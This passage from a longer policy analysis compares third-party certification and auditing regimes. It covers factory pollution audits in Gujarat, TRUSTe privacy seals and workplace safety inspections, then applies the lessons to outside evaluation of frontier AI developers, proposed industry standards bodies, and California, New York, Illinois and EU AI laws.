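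A regulator deciding whether to encourage certification wants to know how much it changes a facility's conduct, so the 25-day figure is relevant. A customer choosing between two factories wants to know which one breaks the law less now, and the certificate indicates a difference of about four days. If troubled firms seek certification and improve because of it, certification can do a lot of good even though customers learn very little from it.

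The estimate of 25 days is less reliable than the four-day gap. It relies partly on the assumption that a facility's past emissions affected its compliance only by making it more or less likely to seek certification. This is questionable because a plant that emits more may find the rules harder to meet. Potoski and Prakash report similar results from several other statistical models, but they acknowledge that other voluntary programmes may explain part of the effect.

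If certification did have this effect, the law may help explain it. An outside auditor can uncover violations that regulators then punish, so a facility with violations to hide takes a greater risk by hiring one. This is the difference in cost that Spence's condition requires. The certificate also impressed regulators more than consumers. All nine state and federal regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed recognised it as a sign of some commitment, but only one of three plant managers described it as a signal to consumers.

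In their later book *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski found that certified facilities also pollute less on average. Lim and Prakash cite this work and a 2002 study by Russo that linked certification to lower air emissions at American electronics plants, but they describe the literature on voluntary programmes as inconclusive.

There is similar research on OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing risks to workers' health and safety. *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) examined 211 listed American manufacturers with the certificate. After certification, their safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability improved more than expected. The gains were larger in firms with complex, closely linked operations, where a fault can spread quickly. However, a firm may seek certification just as new managers are improving everything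 else, and the effects of their work could then be mistaken for effects of the certificate.

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) worried that a standard for procedures may be a poor guide to actual injuries. Their working paper, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. BSI, which sells such certificates, says the research compared certified workplaces with uncertified ones of similar size and industry and is evidence that these systems improve safety. BSI stands to gain from this reading, but the injury data did not come from the certifiers.

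### Process and result

ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 certify a process, which means an auditor confirms that a firm has certain procedures and uses them. A certificate for a result confirms that a measurement, such as the amount of ammonia in a factory's waste water, is within a limit. Certifying a process is less direct, because a firm can follow its procedures well and still set its goals too low, as Responsible Care's members were free to do.

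Results are a poor basis for certification when the harm is rare, because even a careless operator can easily go many years without an accident, as the reactor meltdown example showed.

Firms can also prepare for a measurement. A factory that knows when the auditor is coming can switch on its pollution filters that morning and switch them off in the evening. An unannounced visit makes this harder. During such a visit, the auditor can also test the emergency plan rather than read it, by setting off an alarm and watching what the staff do. This shows whether the plan works without anyone having to wait for an accident.

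### Who hires the auditor

Measuring results doesn't help if the auditor makes up the measurements. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to get a yearly pollution audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some paid as little as 10,000. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

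Gujarat's rules already limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same factory and let the regulator withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But a new auditor also depended on factories for business, so a reputation for leniency was still valuable.

With the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial at 473 factories, about half of which came under a new system:

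- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

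Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the other factories without warning their auditors. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution under both systems.

| Share of pollution readings | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
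| Within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, their reports of compliance were correct about 66 per cent of the time under the usual system and 92 per cent under the new one. The usual system's figure was only about 10 percentage points higher than a regulator could have achieved by assuming, without any audit, that every reading complied.

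The false readings also tended to fall just below the limit, presumably because a reading there attracts less attention than a very low one. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings under the usual system were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Only 19 per cent of the engineers' readings were in that range, and 59 per cent were above the limit.

Auditors reported more honestly under the new system because the terms of their work had changed, not because they were better auditors. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new one.

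Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. The accuracy bonus may have helped, because reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. They also give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing figures. If factories still chose their auditors, the threat of rechecks would have to outweigh what auditors gained by being lenient. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to pay for the laboratory tests.

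Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the usual system (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, but the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11, though they give reasons for believing those readings were genuine.

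The reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, according to tentative estimates that rest on strong assumptions. The trial was also short, at two years. If the system had lasted longer, the engineers who did the rechecks might have begun to collude with auditors.

TRUSTe had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. It earned a fee only when it certified a site, so each refusal reduced its income in the short run. A certifier that cares about its long-term reputation has some reason to be strict, but Duflo and colleagues point out that in the United States, even markets dominated by a few large auditors have not reliably produced honest reports.

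### Losing a certificate

Rechecks deter cheating by raising its expected cost. In the worked example, an unsafe firm could get the certificate for 8 and make 10 in extra sales, a gain of 2. With a one in five chance of a recheck that would expose it, the firm would stop cheating if exposure cost it more than 10, so losing the certificate for two years would be enough.

Cheating was much less risky at TRUSTe. Edelman found a report of only two revoked certificates in the company's ten-year history. By his figures, TRUSTe typically had around 30 untrustworthy members at a time from 2000 onwards. If both revocations involved untrustworthy members, such a member had less than a 1 per cent chance of losing its seal in any year. At that rate, exposure would have to cost the unsafe firm in the worked example about 300, or 30 times its extra sales from the certificate, to deter it.

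TRUSTe relied heavily on users' complaints to discover violations. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had also promised to review every member each year, but the FTC (2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that it skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe said it had carried out most of its reviews. It settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped. The FTC had endorsed private seals in 1999 as an alternative to broad regulation of online privacy.

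Some remedies would also put the certifier at risk. Edelman suggests publishing customer complaints and making certifiers liable when they negligently approve a bad site. TRUSTe, by contrast, told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal to test auditors by secretly changing what they measure and checking whether they report the change.

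### Who acts on the certificate

Customers respond to some certificates. Hui and Liu (2022) studied a technical fault that removed the quality certificates from every listing on a large online marketplace. They found that shoppers disliked advertisements, but certificates reduced this dislike and increased sales from advertising. Edelman cites an earlier study of price comparison sites in which shops with seals could charge more without losing customers. Such responses give honest sellers a reason to get certified, but they also reward dishonest sellers who get the same certificate, so they are useful only if cheating is expensive.

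In Gujarat the audience was the regulator, which could fine a factory, order it to close, or have its electricity cut off. About a tenth of the factories had lost their utilities at least once in the year before the trial. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

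The factories cut their pollution accordingly, with nearly all of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. Factories slightly above the limit still had little reason to change, even though their auditors now reported truthfully.

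## Outside evaluation and audit of AI developers

People use the word "audit" for three kinds of examination of an AI developer. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network. A framework audit checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. A management certification confirms that the company has procedures for handling risk and uses them, much as ISO 14001 certification does for factories.

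These examinations can give very different results for the same company. Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that can write working attack software until at most 50 employees can access the model's weights. An evaluator finds that the model can write such software. A framework auditor finds that 400 employees could access the weights on release day. A certifier confirms that the company has a written access policy, a manager responsible for it and a yearly review. All three may be correct, but only the framework audit shows that the developer broke its commitment.

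### Testing what a model can do

AI developers still do most capability evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards (the reports that developers publish about new models) and finds that 68 per cent were internal. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

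Outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on this kind of assessment. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, while Apollo had 15 to 20 people.

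Most evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. They rarely get more than a few weeks for testing and sometimes get only days. A company may also update the model halfway through testing, which invalidates the earlier results. A few evaluators have received more access, including to the model's written-out reasoning and to versions without safeguards. Those versions matter because a test of the finished product partly measures its filters, and an evaluator also needs to know what the model could do if someone got past them.

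Companies have some good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or lose control of the weights. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) drew on 39 experts to match kinds of access with their risks and possible precautions. Protected computing environments, in which the evaluator can't copy the model and the company can't see the tests, may also help. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried them out, but so far only with small models that are not in commercial use.

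A test that finds no dangerous abilities doesn't show that a model is safe, because the evaluator may have failed to draw out an ability the model has. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots and only asked them questions. Such a test can miss what the same model does when it works alone for hours with access to a computer.

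*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects that these regimes reverse the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until an outsider shows that a particular system is dangerous. Yet evaluators admit that they can't establish that a system is safe. The essay quotes the UK institute's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". The objection is strong against relying on capability evaluations alone, but weaker against a rule that lets developers release a model only after convincing an examiner that its safeguards work.

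Outside evaluators depend on developers for access even when they don't depend on them for money. METR doesn't take funding from frontier developers, and taxpayers fund the UK institute, but neither can examine an unreleased model unless its developer agrees. In a comment on Buck's post *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a reader writes that an evaluator may lose its access if it reports something damaging, but becomes complicit if it keeps quiet to preserve that access. The reader compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that did not expose the fraud at Enron, one of its largest clients.

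### Checking a company against its own framework

Framework audits are much rarer. One of the first, according to Brundage and colleagues, was METR's review of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by two Claude models. METR examined the company's methods and evidence. It also read an unredacted version of a safety document so that it could say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. Even in the most in-depth pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of in early 2026, evaluators had interviewed very few employees, and no outsider had explicitly assessed a frontier developer's safety culture.

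Vague promises are one obstacle to auditing. An auditor can check how many people had access to a model's weights, but not whether access was "appropriately limited". Brundage and colleagues say that companies have often not made claims specific enough to verify. A developer that wants a credible audit therefore has to write a stricter framework first, which also makes violations easier to catch.

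The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 would check whether companies follow their safety practices and commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Because they would work inside the company, they could see how a decision was made instead of reading about it afterwards. But an evaluator who spends months in a company's offices may come to share its outlook, and the company could end the arrangement unless a contract or a law prevented it.

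### Certifying the management system

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibility, set objectives, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An outside certifier checks that the organisation meets these requirements, usually with a full audit every three years and shorter visits in between. The organisation chooses and pays the certifier, although national accreditation bodies supervise certifiers. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received certification.

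ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't limit a model's capabilities or require a company to hold back a dangerous model. A company can pass by setting modest objectives and meeting them, which was also a weakness of Responsible Care. The certificate may still be useful to a bank that wants to know whether its supplier keeps records and has someone in charge, but it gives the public little information about catastrophic risk.

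Frontier developers also hire auditors to check their ordinary information security against standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These audits are well established, but Brundage and colleagues find that examination of AI-specific security, including the protection of model weights, is far less developed.

AIUC-1, a newer standard, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). It combines a review of a firm's procedures with repeated technical tests of the agent. Insurers can use the results to decide what to cover and at what price. Because insurers have to pay for accidents, they want to know the real risk, which gives the certifier a better incentive than TRUSTe had. However, that incentive extends only to losses the policy would cover. AIUC-1 is also aimed mainly at businesses that sell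 or use agents, and it doesn't determine whether a frontier developer should train or release its next model.

### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

An evaluation reduces risk only if someone acts on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on third-party evaluations. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

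| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

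The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so a company can't easily dismiss the adverse findings as outsiders' concerns. A "specific and proportionate" response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding.

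For example, if an evaluator publishes a way around a model's filter and the company announces that it has retrained the filter because of the report, the response counts. It doesn't count if the company only thanks the evaluator or fixes the filter without announcing it. The 86 per cent is therefore not the share of findings that companies ignored. If they had fixed half of the 154 problems without saying so, the share left unfixed would be 43 per cent.

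The sample also leaves out unpublished evaluations. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found problems that developers fixed before release, and some successes like these may never be reported publicly. Failures can also go unpublished because confidential contracts often restrict what evaluators can say.

One advantage of the strict definition is that when a company changes its model and credits an outside report, the report probably caused or hastened the change. The study found 25 such cases among the 179 findings. Outside evaluation can evidently change what developers do, but the public record doesn't show that it does so reliably.

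The Belfer Center researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding government action. At that rate, even if binding action cost a company $100 million, the expected penalty from an adverse finding would be less than $500,000.

The researchers also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up would make companies' responses more consistent. One simple model is the American rule that the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to safety recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, though the secretary may decline to follow them. If AI developers had to say within 90 days whether they had fixed a problem, planned to fix it or disagreed with the finding, outsiders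 would no longer have to guess why a company hadn't responded.

### How deep an audit can go

Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier AI audit have a stated assurance level, so that readers know how much to trust the audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor may see | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
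| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden on purpose | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems, decision records, and staff in several departments | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Every relevant system, record and employee | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
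| 4 | Continuous | All of this, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was not yet feasible.

For a large developer, the fee for an audit matters less than the staff time it takes, the risk that the auditor will leak secrets, and the chance of a bad report just before a release.

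The proposal covers whole companies because an audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead. A company might have excellent safeguards on its public chatbot and weak ones on a stronger model that only its own researchers use. Employees who spoke to Mills said that by late 2026, the models that worried them most were unreleased.

Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that perform or sell AI assessments, so they stand to gain if demand for audits grows. But they acknowledge the conflict of interest in letting companies pay their own auditors. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry-wide levy, but don't choose among them because there is little evidence on which works best. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the board that has supervised the auditors of American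 public companies since the Enron scandal.

### A standards body for frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a single American body to test frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. Brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel members.

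The leading AI developers would fund the new body, but its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model might have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. It would then announce when a pause should begin, which no one is assigned to do under the companies' conditional promises to pause.

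Shared funding is better than letting each developer hire its own examiner, because a company that dislikes its result can't switch to another one. The funders could still jointly cut the body's budget. The arrangement is weaker on access, since a test lasting up to 30 days is roughly a level 1 audit, and a test before release comes too late for a model that the company has already used internally for months. Failing the test would have no binding consequence in the voluntary stage, but it would have a serious one if developers had to pass to enter the American market.

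In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, Marcus calls the FINRA model excellent, provided that the body is transparent and independent. He particularly welcomes the independent experts because the US government has been considering taking a stake in AI companies. Owning shares in a developer would give the government a financial reason to go easy on it.

Hassabis hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body, and OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). But Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026).

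*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. By late September they planned to launch without it around the turn of the year, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This is a major change to the proposal, because FINRA can discipline brokers only as long as the law makes it hard for them to leave, whereas a developer could leave a purely private authority after a bad result, and Meta could never join. Antitrust law may also limit what the members can do to each other, as it did in the chemical industry.

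Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's. Rivals have the necessary skill and good reason to look for faults, but the testing could expose trade secrets, and each developer might be lenient in return for lenient treatment.

### Licensed private verifiers

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) that governments license competing private regulators to oversee AI developers. A government would specify the results the regulators must achieve and require each developer to buy oversight from one of them. Competition would give the regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods.

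It would also give verifiers a reason to be lenient, because the developer still chooses and pays them. Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and many of them filed false readings. Whether licensing works therefore depends on the government checking the verifiers' work and actually withdrawing licences. The government would need some technical staff of its own to do this, but a shortage of such staff is one of the main arguments for using private verifiers.

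California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary version. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would certify developers, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself against some lawsuits. This protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it could weaken safety if certification were too easy to get. In the earlier worked example, liability provided 20 of the developer's 60.5 in benefits from following the safety procedure. A developer that got the certificate without following the procedure could lose much of that incentive.

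| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the examiner | What the examiner may see | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, voluntary stage | One body for everyone, funded by developers | Models up to 30 days before release | Nothing binding |
| Hassabis's body, compulsory stage | The same | At least the same | No deployment in the United States |
| The three companies' own authority | The companies would set it up themselves | Not announced | No government enforcement |
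| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | Whatever the licence requires | No certificate, and loss of the benefits or permission attached to it |
| Frontier AI audit, level 2 | Usually the developer, until another source of funds exists | Key systems, records and staff | A critical report, and any response from customers, insurers or regulators |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer | Not specified in the timetable | Review by the company's own board committee |

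### The auditors that the accord requires

The White House accord's audit arrangements are weak on all three questions. Each company hires its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's usual system. The published timetable sets a date for hiring the auditor but no minimum level of access. A bad report would go to people inside the company, which would have no duty to publish it and would face no announced penalty. A careless company could therefore meet the deadline with a narrow review of its paperwork, even if a more cautious one chose a demanding auditor and gave it full access.

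Choosing an auditor is also difficult, because the field is so small that personal ties to AI companies are hard to avoid. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, says he joined after the investigation ended.

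Larger contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, and they have fewer such ties. But Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out basic questions, such as how often a model writes software with security flaws. A company may therefore have to choose between an auditor that knows frontier models well and one that looks independent. It could hire both, with the independent firm in charge and the specialists disclosing their ties.

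Even a good auditor has limited power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the relevant outsiders, and a requirement to fix the faults.

The accord's audits would be cheap to improve because it has only six signatories. The companies could pay into a common fund, have a third party assign the auditors, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests unannounced. If each audit cost $1 million and the repeat tests added a fifth to that, the total would be $7.2 million, about Anthropic's hourly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Similar changes made auditors in Gujarat much more honest, but the factories that cut their pollution were mainly those with the most to fear from the regulator, and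 no regulator enforces the accord.

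## How law changes the calculation and what AI laws have done so far

Gujarat's auditors had the backing of a regulator that could close a factory. Penalties are the most obvious way for law to change what a company does, but law can also make a developer pay for the harm it causes or hold its competitors to the same rule. Even the prospect of a law may persuade developers to act early, in the hope that legislators will decide not to regulate them.

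### Penalties, liability and a common floor

A penalty makes skipping a required procedure, such as a test, more expensive even if no accident follows, because the developer still has to pay if the regulator finds out. Penalties can therefore help prevent kinds of disasters that have never happened, but only if legislators know which procedure to require.

Liability leaves that choice to the developer, which pays only if its model causes harm and a court holds it responsible. In the compliance condition, liability raises s, the developer's share of an accident's cost. Liability works poorly for accidents that would bankrupt the company and for harm that victims can't trace to a particular model.

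A rule that binds every developer also lowers the cost of complying, because a careful firm no longer loses business to rivals that skip the procedure. Such a rule can raise standards outside the place that adopts it, because a developer can't easily train separate models to different standards for Illinois and Texas. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard among the American states.

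### Regulating oneself to keep the law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, 2000) explains how a law can affect firms before it exists. People who want a law have to spend money and effort informing themselves, organising and lobbying. If firms improve their conduct first, the law would add less, and its supporters may decide it is no longer worth fighting for.

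Suppose a strict safety law is worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost the public 60 (invented figures), for a net gain of 40. If firms voluntarily provide safety worth slightly more than 40, the law would add slightly less than 60, so the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The public does about as well as it would have by campaigning, and the firms avoid the strictest requirements. But if the campaign would cost 90, perhaps because the government is hostile to regulation, the firms need to provide only slightly more than 10 to prevent it.

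Maxwell and colleagues tested this idea on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Releases fell more where the threat was greater. Places with many conservationists differ in other ways too, so the threat may not fully explain the larger reductions.

If firms improve only to prevent a law, their effort may fade when the threat of that law fades. How quickly this happens depends on what they did. A factory that has installed a filter will probably keep using it if it is cheap to run, whereas an AI developer can withdraw a promise by publishing a new document.

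AI companies' behavior loosely fits this account. In December 2025 President Trump moved to block state AI laws. Two months later Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and its reasons included a political climate that had turned against regulation. In September 2026, after a summer of accidents and while federal bills were circulating, six companies signed the White House accord. But each decision has other plausible explanations, and Anthropic's main argument was about competitors.

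### When firms follow through

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines what happens after a firm has promised to regulate itself. It covers American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to policing their own conduct by joining a scheme in which the EPA reduced penalties for firms that found and reported their own violations.

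Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, or if they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

A threat may therefore be better at getting firms to make promises than at getting them to keep them. This is consistent with Maxwell and colleagues, who were writing about a law that might one day apply to a whole industry, while Short and Toffel measured pressure on individual facilities. A facility that signs up because an inspector has just threatened it may only want to end the threat. The finding about surveillance is probably more useful for AI, because governments have so far been better at collecting promises from developers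 than at monitoring what they do afterwards.

### What inspections achieve

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some employers in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.1 to 17.7 per cent. The cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

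Levine (2012) told Congress that the study used workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own injury logs because inspectors often make a firm keep better records. The firm's logged injuries can then rise even if its workplace becomes safer.

The agency chose firms at random, but the study wasn't a true randomised trial because the researchers didn't have the list the agency drew from. Instead, they matched comparison firms on industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate.

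The same team later studied a federal programme that did choose workplaces for inspection by lottery. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that serious injuries fell by 3 per cent at the chosen workplaces. The sample was much larger, at 13,251 workplaces, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each inspection cost the agency about $3,400 and prevented an estimated 0.8 injuries, or about $4,250 per injury prevented.

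Inspections therefore probably reduce injuries, though perhaps by less than the California figure suggests. Neither study measures how many employers fix hazards because an inspector might come, so the total effect of enforcement could be larger. By contrast, outside certification of Responsible Care members' management systems had no detectable effect on accidents. A government inspector can order a firm to fix a fault and fine it for refusing.

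### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the later bill left out, including yearly independent audits and fines of up to 10 per cent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a wider shift in state bills after SB 1047, from liability towards transparency.

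Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

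All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. They must not stop employees who work on these risks from reporting dangers. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for missing or false documents, unreported incidents or breaking its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm. Only the state's attorney general can sue for this penalty.

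Legislators weakened the bill shortly before passing it. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and made some incidents reportable only if they caused harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

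New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It places similar duties on large frontier developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also sets up an AI office within the state's financial regulator.

Illinois followed with SB 315. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 and that legislators modelled it on the other two laws. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that independent auditors will have to examine developers' safety practices every year. California had dropped this requirement. The annual audits could matter more than the fines, because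 an outsider would regularly check whether a developer follows its framework. The auditors' independence will be as important as it was in Gujarat.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this category. Providers of these models must also test them, reduce their serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

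These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The Commission has said that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". The legal duties behind the Code give signatories a stronger reason to keep their word than the White House pledges did.

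No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under the state laws or the European rules by early December 2026. The Commission's enforcement powers were then four months old. Among the state laws, California's had been in force for almost a year, Illinois's was five months old, and New York's had not yet taken effect.

### What the fines amount to

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $95,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum fines with that revenue. The SB 1047 figures assume a model that needed $1 billion of computing.

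| Law | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | About half an hour |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed), first violation | $100 million | About 18 hours |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed), later violations | $300 million | About 2 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | About 11 days |

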